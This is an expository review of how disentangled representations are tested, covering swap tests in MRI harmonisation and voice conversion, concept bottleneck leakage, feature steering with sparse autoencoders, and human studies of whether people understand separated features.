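MRI scanners differ in how bright they make each tissue. Harmonisation methods convert scans to a common appearance by keeping the anatomy part and replacing the contrast part, which is half of a swap test. *Information-based Disentangled Representation Learning for Unsupervised MR Harmonization* (2021) introduced CALAMITI, which uses an information bottleneck, a limit on how much information a representation may hold. *Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization Enriched by Biomedical Semantic Style* (2026) describes CALAMITI as using the mutual information between anatomy and style to separate them. CALAMITI does not need travelling subjects, people scanned on several machines within a short time. It outperformed other unsupervised methods in the 2021 paper's own comparison.

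Travelling subjects, people scanned on more than one machine, are the best way to judge a swap because the output can be compared with a real scan of the same person. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) converted such people's scans to the style of a GE machine and compared the results with their real GE scans. An earlier system, HACA3, preserved the anatomy but got the contrast wrong on scanners it had not seen. A diffusion autoencoder that did not separate anatomy from contrast matched the contrast but changed the size of the ventricles and the shape of the brain's folds. Testing only anatomy or only contrast would have missed one of these failures. The paper's own method came closer to the real scans than either system.

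Without a real scan to compare with, similarity scores are hard to interpret. *A Target-Free Harmonization Method for MRI* (2026) combines the content of one image with the style of another and reports that the outputs were closer to the style image than to the content image on two pixel-based measures. This shows that the decoder uses the style part. But if the two images show different people, a decoder that copied the style image would score highest. The evidence that the anatomy stayed the same comes from example pictures.

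Test data also affects how well anatomy appears to survive a change of contrast. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) measured this with Dice scores. On a uniform research collection, its own method, HACA3 and a third system all scored between 0.88 and 0.90. On clinical scans of 20 people, they scored 0.78, 0.70 and 0.38, respectively. The two older systems had trained on the research collection, so their good scores there were weak evidence of how they would perform on scans from other hospitals.

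None of these systems cleanly tests the mutual information term, because the later ones rely on other losses. *Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization* notes that compressing scans into a small representation blurs fine anatomical detail. A part labeled "anatomy" could therefore preserve every large structure and still lose a small lesion.

### Words and voices

Voice conversion makes a recording sound as if someone else had spoken the same words. The domain is the speaker, so z_c should hold the words and z_d the voice. In *VQMIVC*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2021) trained a system on 90 English speakers, without transcripts or speaker labels, and tested it on 20 others. The system turns speech into a sequence of content codes, one speaker vector and a pitch curve, and training penalises the vCLUB estimate between each pair.

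Their main test uses the same-domain control. They decoded each utterance twice, first with its own speaker vector and then with one from another utterance by the same person. Both versions should have the same words because the voice is the same. They checked this with a speech recogniser.

| Penalty weight | Estimate for content and speaker | Character errors, own vector | Character errors, other vector | Speaker read from content |
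|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.65 | 23.4% | 35.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 8.55 | 12.8% | 13.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 8.00 | 12.3% | 12.9% | 9.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.52 | 12.7% | 12.9% | 9.3% |

Without the penalty, swapping in another utterance's vector raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points, because that vector also contained information about the other utterance's words. With the strongest penalty, the increase was 0.2 points. The probe result in the last column hardly changed, since the probe tests for voice information in the content codes, and here information about the words had leaked into the vector.

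The estimate is still 5.52 in the last row, where the swap is almost clean. CLUB's estimate may be far above the true mutual information, or the speaker vector may contain information about the words and the decoder may ignore it. The swap test can't distinguish between these explanations.

When the system converted speech to a different person's voice, the character error rate was 14.9% with the penalty and 38.0% without it, compared with 3.5% for the original recordings. Most of the errors added with the penalty probably come from reconstruction, because decoding utterances from their own parts gave an error rate above 12%. AutoVC, an older system that relies on a narrow bottleneck, reached 15.7%, so there are other ways to preserve the words besides the penalty.

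A speech recogniser cannot detect whether the voice changed. Speaker classifiers can, but *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) found that the speaker information they measure is not the same as how similar two voices sound to people.

Newer systems often separate words from voice by limiting capacity alone. *Kanade* (Huang, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) limits the content to 12.5 or 25 discrete tokens per second and uses one continuous vector for everything that stays constant. In their tests, earlier systems often left speaker information in the content tokens, even when training included adversarial losses. When z_d is swapped in such a system, the decoder can take the voice from z_c and ignore the new z_d.

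The result depends on the capacity of the content part. *LinearVC* (2025) kept character errors below 4% with only 16 dimensions. Above 200 dimensions, an automatic judge rated the converted speech as less similar to the target speaker, probably because the content part also carried some of the original voice. But *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (2026) found that a bottleneck trained only to rebuild its input compresses speech without doing much to separate content from voice. Kanade may do better because its extra vector gives the voice another route to the decoder.

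The same study found that some pitch information always remains in the content, because the words constrain a sentence's intonation. A part that holds only words would therefore fail a test for the complete absence of pitch information.

### Swapping one factor at a time

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from two parts to many. It compared six methods on video, audio and time series, where some factors, such as hair colour, stay constant and others, such as movement, change over time. Training does not reveal which coordinates control which factor, so one of the paper's procedures exchanges a set of coordinates between two samples, decodes the result, and uses a trained judge to identify which factor changed. Repeating this many times assigns each factor its own set of coordinates.

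A second round of swaps tests whether exchanging one set changes its factor and preserves the others. If a clip has five factors and the test swaps one, a decoder that ignores the swap gets four of the five right. Barami and colleagues take a weighted average of how well the swapped factor changes and how well the others are preserved, but with equal weights that decoder would still score at least 0.5. Their own method averaged 0.79, while the other five, including an ordinary variational autoencoder at 0.67, scored between 0.66 and 0.69. Results were better on a simpler swap of everything constant against everything that changes, where the best method scored 0.87.

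That method, called SKD, came last on a measure of whether each group of coordinates predicts only one factor. The two rankings cover slightly different datasets, but they suggest that neither good swaps nor clean decoding guarantees the other.

For videos without labels, Barami and colleagues used a vision-language model as the judge. On 100 samples from a collection of real talking faces, the model agreed with human labels every time for sex but only 63% of the time for shirt colour. If it is equally accurate on decoded videos, even a perfect swap of shirt colour would score about 63%. The result is also limited by which factors are on the list. If a set of coordinates changes both hair colour and apparent age, but age is not on the list, the procedure will label the set "hair colour". Similarly, a block can be labelled "invariant" even though it contains domain information, if the judge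 has no label for that information.

On the same real faces, swapping the coordinates for sex between two videos produced a partly visible change, but the result was blurry and the background changed too. Barami and colleagues warn against relying on such pictures because researchers can pick favourable examples and some models give different results each time.

### Swapping skills between drivers

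*Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* represents each of 95 drivers in a racing simulator by a vector with six slices, one for each subskill, such as gaze control or vehicle handling. During training, a driver sometimes receives one slice from another driver, the donor. No real recording of this imaginary driver can exist, whereas in the earlier examples a recording could at least in principle show the right answer. Instead, a second network takes the predicted lap as input and has to output the donor's score for the swapped subskill.

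The study also trained the model without these counterfactual swaps. The table gives the racing results, with standard errors in brackets.

| Measure | With swaps in training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Each slice predicts its own subskill better than others | 3.25 (0.79) | 1.24 (0.08) |
| A swap changes mainly the targeted features | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| A slice affects its expected feature more than other slices do | 2.11 (0.46) | 1.76 (0.19) |

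All three measures fell when training left out the swaps, including in a smaller baseball dataset. But in both sports, only the drop in the first measure, which concerns decoding, is large compared with the standard errors. So the evidence that training on swaps made the edits themselves cleaner is weak.

The loss may explain this, because after a swap it evaluates only the score for the swapped subskill and does not penalise changes in the other five. The error in predicting real laps was 2.75 with or without the swaps, so predictive accuracy would not have revealed any difference. A swap loss for a split into z_c and z_d should therefore cover both what has to change and what has to stay the same.

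### Prototypes in a skin lesion classifier

Some researchers claim interpretability without swapping any part. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* presents CausalProto, which classifies magnified photographs of skin lesions. One encoder is meant to capture "causal" features of the disease, and another to capture "spurious" features such as imaging artefacts. A vCLUB penalty keeps the two sets of features apart. The network compares the causal features with stored prototypes, each taken from a real training image, so a doctor can see which earlier cases a new lesion resembles. It also averages its prediction over 50 prototypes of spurious features, so that no single artefact decides the diagnosis.

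The study tested diagnosis on three datasets. On HAM10000, the penalty raised balanced accuracy, which gives every diagnosis equal weight, from 75.2% to 80.5%. It also lowered the vCLUB estimate from 0.35 to 0.07, which is expected because training minimises that estimate. Purity, which measures whether a causal prototype is consistently associated with one diagnosis, rose from 0.55 to 0.82.

An artefact can be just as consistent. Suppose doctors place a ruler mainly beside lesions they suspect are melanomas. A prototype that responded to rulers would then have high purity. The losses would even favour keeping the ruler in the causal part, because it helps predict the label. CausalProto has no artefact labels or reconstruction loss, so nothing requires the spurious part to represent the ruler. The penalty only discourages encoding it in both parts at once.

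The evidence that the network ignores artefacts is a set of example images in which heatmaps highlight the lesion and avoid the artefacts, and the prototypes look similar to the new case. The study concludes from these that the explanations match expert reasoning and strengthen clinical trust, but it tested neither claim with doctors. A more direct test would add the same ruler to images with and without melanoma, then check whether the causal part or its nearest prototype changes. Without such a test, "causal" describes only the block's intended role, as does "invariant" for a block given that name.

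### Steering named features

Mueller and colleagues found that clean decoding did not ensure clean editing in two language models, neither of which was trained to separate features. They located the features with sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. To imitate confounding, they made two of the sentences' four known properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, occur together more often in the autoencoders' training data.

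Each property was usually spread over about ten features. Probes trained with labels identified the properties about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and less well above that. One type of autoencoder, which learns from differences between pairs of sentences, stayed stable even at a correlation of 1.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the models by setting the feature that best matched a property to five times its highest normal value, and measured the effect with probes on the last layer. They define selectivity as the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other properties. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and autoencoders. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are spread over seven to nine values, so each is on average about half as large as the intended effect. Stronger correlation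 in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective, so confounding does not explain these side effects.

The features also did not interact: steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. So features can act separately and still affect the same property. The same can happen with z_c and z_d, because zero mutual information between them doesn't restrict how the decoder uses them. For example, if a decoder sets an image's brightness to z_c + z_d, changing either one changes the brightness, even if the two are independent.

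Setting a feature to five times its maximum is an extreme edit. A swap inserts values from real data, so its side effects may be smaller.

### Named concepts with unnamed information

Concept bottleneck models predict the label from named concepts alone, so a doctor who sees that the model got a concept wrong can correct it and get a new prediction. A misleading concept name can therefore affect someone who relies on it.

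Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. Training can lead the model to encode this information in the concept scores. For example, grade scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "high grade", but the difference between them might signal that the cancer has spread. If a doctor corrects the grade, the correction removes this signal, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to grade.

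They measure this kind of leakage as the extra information that a learned concept ĉ has about the label, compared with the true concept c:

leakage = max( 0, ( I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ) / H(y) )

Suppose the label is a balanced yes-or-no answer. If the true concept agrees with the label in 75% of cases and the learned concept agrees with it in 95%, the leakage is 0.71 − 0.19 = 0.52 bits.

High accuracy does not rule out the problem. On images of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted concepts and labels with 100% accuracy. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. A model that handles corrections well may still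 have leakage.

The score is estimated here with KSG, so the earlier warnings about low estimates apply. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a different measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They tested it mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to compute it.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws a distinction that applies directly to z_c. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about its concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. High accuracy is evidence of sufficiency, but calling a block "invariant" means claiming that it contains no domain information.

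Removing all leakage may reduce accuracy too much. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a useful model needs other information. In a bird classification task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage had 47.6% accuracy at identifying species. A model with 500 extra, unnamed numbers had 73.3% accuracy, predicted the concepts about equally well, and responded better to corrections.

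This worked because Espinosa Zarlenga trained the model with an added loss that required it to predict the species correctly after its predicted concept values were replaced with the true ones. The final classifier then weighted the concepts much as the leak-free model did, with an average of 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species being the same. Without the added loss, only 2.0 were the same, and some of the leaky models barely responded to corrections.

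Extra information therefore harms editing less when it has its own place in the representation and training includes edits. In the bird model, a reader can see that the 500 unnamed numbers exist because they are separate from the concepts, but a reader could not tell from the label that a block called "invariant" contains scanner information.

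## Do people understand the separated features?

A swap test can show that a feature behaves as its name suggests, but not that a person understands it. In *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) define transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its users, so only a test with users can establish it. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* and found only 128 with any kind of human study.

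A human study can also measure preference instead of understanding. In one of three user studies in *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), 23 people compared two lists of concepts for each of eight images. People may prefer one list without being able to predict what the model will do.

### Matching a target with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understood a model's representation by measuring how well they could use it. Participants see two images that the same model generated from different representations. One is the target, and the other changes as they move sliders, one for each coordinate of its representation. A counter shows how closely the images agree. Participants try to reach 90% agreement and may skip a target after 30 seconds of active work. Someone who knows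 what each slider does can go almost straight to the right setting.

Ross and colleagues used two artificial datasets with five known factors each. In dSprites, a simple figure varies in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. In Sinelines, each curve is a straight line plus a wave, and the factors are slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, they compared three models with five coordinates: one whose coordinates were the true factors, a variational autoencoder, and a plain autoencoder, which learns only to rebuild its input and has a reputation for unreadable coordinates.

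Ninety people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Fifteen people per dataset did the slider task, with five targets for each of the three models. The other 60 did a simpler task in which they looked at an image and guessed whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. To help them, half had example images for each level, and half had traversals, which are rows of images in which only that coordinate changes.

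| Data and model | Disentanglement score | Targets matched with sliders | Correct guesses, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |
| dSprites, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 76% |
| dSprites, plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 61% |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 83% | 65% |
| Sinelines, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 67% |
| Sinelines, plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 81% |

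The disentanglement score is 1 if each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. On both datasets, the models ranked in the same order on the slider task as on this score. After a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests, only the gap between the true factors and the plain autoencoder remained significant, so the variational autoencoder's middle rank is less certain.

Participants' comments in a small pilot study fit these results. One person named all five true factors of dSprites while working on the first target. With the variational autoencoder, the same person was confused by two sliders that moved the figure diagonally. The sliders' two coordinates together still determined the figure's position, but neither was purely horizontal or vertical, much like the rotated femur coordinates described earlier.

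Even with the true factors, participants missed a quarter of the dSprites targets and rated the task's difficulty 4.2 out of 7.

### Why guessing one coordinate did not separate the models

In the guessing task, people did best on Sinelines with the plain autoencoder, which ranked last in the slider task. Ross and colleagues found several reasons for this.

Participants could answer by finding the examples that looked most like the image, without working out what the coordinate did. The plain autoencoder made this easier, because its "high" and "low" examples on Sinelines sometimes varied so little that the match was obvious. Matching was harder for some true factors, because a rotation close to zero looks the same as one close to a full turn, and a change in a wave's frequency is nearly invisible when the wave is almost flat. Accuracy was close to 100% for factors such as shape and slope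 but close to the guessing rate of 33% for rotation and phase.

Asking people whether they understood did not reveal the difference either. With the Sinelines examples, participants rated the statement "The dial makes sense" an average of 3.73 out of 5 for both the true factors and the plain autoencoder.

This is a problem for traversals, which researchers commonly use to show that a feature is interpretable. With traversals of dSprites, participants guessed correctly 60% of the time for the true factors, 73% for the variational autoencoder and 56% for the plain autoencoder. The layout also mattered, as people struggled with horizontal position, where the figure moved along the row of images, but were almost always right about vertical position. A traversal also changes one coordinate and holds the rest fixed, so it cannot show how two coordinates interact.

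*GANSlider* (2022) tested a related display with 138 people, who used between one and ten sliders to control an image generator. Adding a strip of preview images to each slider made their actions more goal-oriented, but did not always enable them to interpret the coordinates. A pilot study for *LatentGandr* (2026) compares a newer interface with GANSlider by how accurately people can reconstruct an image. *Structure-aware retinal disentanglement reveals the genetic architecture of ocular and systemic diseases* still uses traversals, moving each coordinate up to three standard deviations in either direction and mapping which parts of the retina change.

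### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then ran the slider task on handwritten digits with another 105 people, 15 per model version. Participants had seven targets and needed 75% agreement.

| Model | Sliders | Targets matched | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 |
| Total correlation penalty | 5 | 62% | 5.0 |
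| Total correlation penalty and digit labels | 5 | 73% | 3.4 |
| Plain autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Total correlation penalty and digit labels | 10 | 71% | 4.4 |

InfoGAN is an image generator trained to maintain high mutual information between its controls and its images. The total correlation model is a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty on dependence among its coordinates. The version with digit labels also has a separate selector for the digit, so the sliders can describe the style of the writing.

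Of these models, the one with the total correlation penalty is the closest to a split trained with a mutual information penalty. Total correlation is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of all the coordinates and the product of their separate distributions. For two coordinates it equals their mutual information. If the coordinates form two parts, then

TC(z) = I(z_c; z_d) + TC(z_c) + TC(z_d)

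The usual penalty on a split covers only the mutual information between the two parts. A total correlation penalty also covers dependence among the coordinates inside each part, so we can infer little about the usual penalty from how total correlation affects people's understanding of the features.

Adding the penalty to the variational autoencoder raised the share of matched targets from 40% to 62%. With 15 people per model, this estimate is imprecise. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 43 percentage points for the increase. Some of the increase may also come from the penalised model drawing a narrower range of images, which would make chance matches more common. It rebuilt real digits less accurately than any other autoencoder in the test. Ross and colleagues doubt that a narrower range explains the overall ranking, because the version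 with digit labels rebuilt digits more accurately than the version without them, and people still did better with it.

The gap between the best and worst models is probably larger than the table shows, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched no targets. They kept 88% of participants for the ten-slider model with digit labels but 42% for the ten-slider plain autoencoder. If all the excluded participants matched nothing, counting them would lower the two completion rates to about 63% and 15%.

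Ten students also did the digit task while thinking aloud, and could write a name next to each slider. With five sliders, students were most consistent in naming the controls of the model with digit labels. Four students called the selector "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit", and most descriptions of one slider mentioned rotation or skew. Without digit labels, students still named the sliders but agreed less. For one slider they wrote "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0".

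People can also match targets without understanding the sliders. When students could not work out what the sliders meant, they moved them one at a time and watched the agreement figure. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. For the model with digit labels, students rated their agreement that they understood many of the coordinates at an average of 3.6 out of 5 with five sliders, but 2.4 with ten. The online participants' completion rate hardly changed, at 73% and 71%.

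### Scores that stand in for people

A study with people is slow, so some researchers use automatic scores of interpretability. Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, compared such scores with disentanglement for five recommendation models on four datasets of CDs, films, local businesses and children's books. Their scores come from two methods for explaining a classifier's prediction:

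- LIME varies the input slightly many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses, whose weights show how much each input matters.
- SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs by averaging how much each one changes it when added to different combinations of the others.

One study trained a separate classifier to predict each factor, such as a preference for one group of film tags, from a user's representation. It then used LIME or SHAP to measure how much each classifier relied on each coordinate of that representation. The interpretability score is high when different classifiers rely on different coordinates. This score correlated with disentanglement, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.95.

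The two scores are closely related because both measure how the same classifiers use the same coordinates. Suppose there are two factors and two coordinates, and LIME or SHAP assigns the same importances as the classifiers' own measure. The first classifier gives the coordinates importances of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of how a coordinate's importance is divided between the factors, which is 1 − h(0.2) = 0.28. The interpretability score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two classifiers' importances, which is also 1 − h(0.2). With more factors the scores differ, but a strong correlation between them is still unsurprising.

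Neither score uses human judgement. A high value means that each coordinate has a distinct role, but people may not be able to recognise that role. For three of the datasets, Dervishaj and colleagues had to create the factors by using an algorithm to sort the 100 most common tags into 20 groups. A coordinate could match one of these groups perfectly even if the group had no obvious name.

The choice of factors may also explain why disentanglement scores are hard to reproduce. For one model on the film data, an earlier paper reported a score of 0.75, but Dervishaj and colleagues, who could not get the original code, obtained 0.19.

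The study found no consistent link between disentanglement and the quality of the recommendations. On the CD data, a simple matrix factorisation model had the highest disentanglement score, but its top ten included only about 4% of the items held out for testing. The top ten from MacridVAE, a model designed to separate users' intentions, included 18%. MacridVAE gave the best recommendations on all four datasets but had the highest disentanglement score on only one.

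### From single coordinates to whole parts

These studies test whether single coordinates have a clear meaning, but separating the features only tells us what each of the two parts represents as a whole. A mutual information penalty does not favour any particular coding within a part, so a network could separate anatomy from scanner perfectly and still do as badly as the plain autoencoder in the slider task.

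The number of coordinates in each part is another obstacle. The two-number parts in Müller and Berens's benchmark would need only four sliders, but many representations have hundreds of coordinates. Ross and colleagues suspect that limited working memory prevents people from interpreting 100 coordinates unless only a few matter at a time. Grouping coordinates helps only if someone can work out the groups. Barami and colleagues note that one factor, such as age or hair colour, may be spread over several coordinates, and that assigning coordinates to factors by hand takes time and can make results worse.

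Ross and colleagues came closest to testing a whole part with the digit selector. All ten students found the model with the selector easier to understand than the plain autoencoder, largely because they could choose the digit directly. This suggests that people easily understand a part when training ties it to a label they already know. But the selector had one setting for each digit, whereas z_c is usually a list of numbers that people can't interpret without a classifier or decoder.

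Their method can be applied to a split if participants predict the effect of a swap instead of moving sliders. In the earlier example with the GE femur and the Philips abdomen, participants would see both images and choose which of several candidate images the decoder would produce from the femur's z_c and the abdomen's z_d.

The candidates would have to differ in small ways, such as femur length, because anyone told that the parts mean "anatomy" and "machine" will expect the same femur with a Philips texture. Wrong predictions would then show where the names mislead people, which an automated swap test does not measure.

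### Factors with no familiar name

Even a perfect separation into the true factors may not produce features that people understand. Whitney argues that disentangled features tend to be interpretable in vision and hearing because people are good at inferring what produced a sight or sound. In unfamiliar domains, disentangled features can be hard to interpret, as in the earlier example of a single variable that forecasts share prices.

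Whitney also imagines videos in which the hue of every pixel changes in proportion to the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled representation would follow this rule exactly, but a table of English object names and their colour changes would be easier to understand.

A reader of Arabic might recognise the rule, and the usual reply to Whitney's argument is similarly that a domain expert can often name factors that mean nothing to other people. Research on heart recordings offers some support for this. *Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder* (Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2021) reduces a single heartbeat to 25 features and reports that many of them can be interpreted. Features learned from ten-second recordings are harder to interpret because, according to *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced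 electrocardiogram models*, they reflect complex patterns that extend over several beats.

Expertise may help least with the features most useful for research. Doctors read a heart recording by comparing it with known waves and intervals, so a feature that matches one of these intervals is easy to name but adds little to what they already measure. *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* looks for information that those measurements miss, and suggests that some of it may be "obscure to human eyes".

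Interpreting the domain-specific features may require a different expert from interpreting the invariant ones. A radiologist can recognise the length of a femur but may not be able to identify a noise pattern that an equipment engineer would recognise.

Naming a feature is also only a first step, as the students' conflicting labels for one digit slider show. In *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (2023), Klein, Carvalho and colleagues trained a model with a total correlation objective on retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions, then named its coordinates from traversals. Changing one coordinate bent the retina up or down, and changing another altered the size of the lesion. But one coordinate for retinal scans combined many features, including marks left by trimming the image.

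In one skin photograph, Klein and colleagues' classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, mainly because of the coordinates for skin brightness and lesion size. They leave an expert to decide whether either coordinate is a shortcut, and report no test with experts. A stronger test would have several dermatologists independently name each coordinate and then predict how changing it would alter a new image.

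### Expert tests in medicine

A limited search of preprints, PubMed and the web found no study in which users or medical experts tried to interpret the parts of a representation separated by a mutual information penalty. Two more papers show that medical researchers use such penalties. *Learning Deep Representations of Cardiac Structures for 4D Cine MRI Image Segmentation* uses MINE to separate domain-invariant from domain-specific features when outlining the heart. *Disentangling Representation using Attributes-based Gaussian Estimation for Medical Sound Diagnosis* (2026) penalises the mutual information between a part that represents chosen attributes and a part that holds the rest.

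The closest expert test found uses a different training method. *Causal Disentanglement for Robust Long-tail Medical Image Generation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the representation of a chest X-ray into one part for the patient's identity and anatomy and another for disease. Training swaps the disease parts of two patients, using one loss to keep each patient's identity the same and another to make the disease features correct. To edit an X-ray, the system generates a new disease part from a text description and combines it with the patient's identity part.

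Ten radiologists compared 100 edited X-rays with the originals, 20 for each of five conditions. On average, they judged that 86% showed the intended condition, from 81% for pneumothorax (air around the lung) to 93% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). They rated how well the edits preserved the anatomy at 4.21 on a scale from 0 to 5. This is half of a swap test with human judges, and it checks whether the edits changed the condition while preserving the anatomy.

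The test is too limited to support Nie and colleagues' conclusion that the ratings confirm the method's reliability for clinical use. The radiologists judged whether each image matched an expected condition, which is easier than diagnosing it without a hint. They did not rate real X-rays of the same conditions, so we don't know what score a perfect image would have received. They judged only finished images, and never said what a feature represented or predicted what changing it would do. Their ratings are therefore evidence that the edits were fairly clean, but not that the radiologists understood the features behind them.
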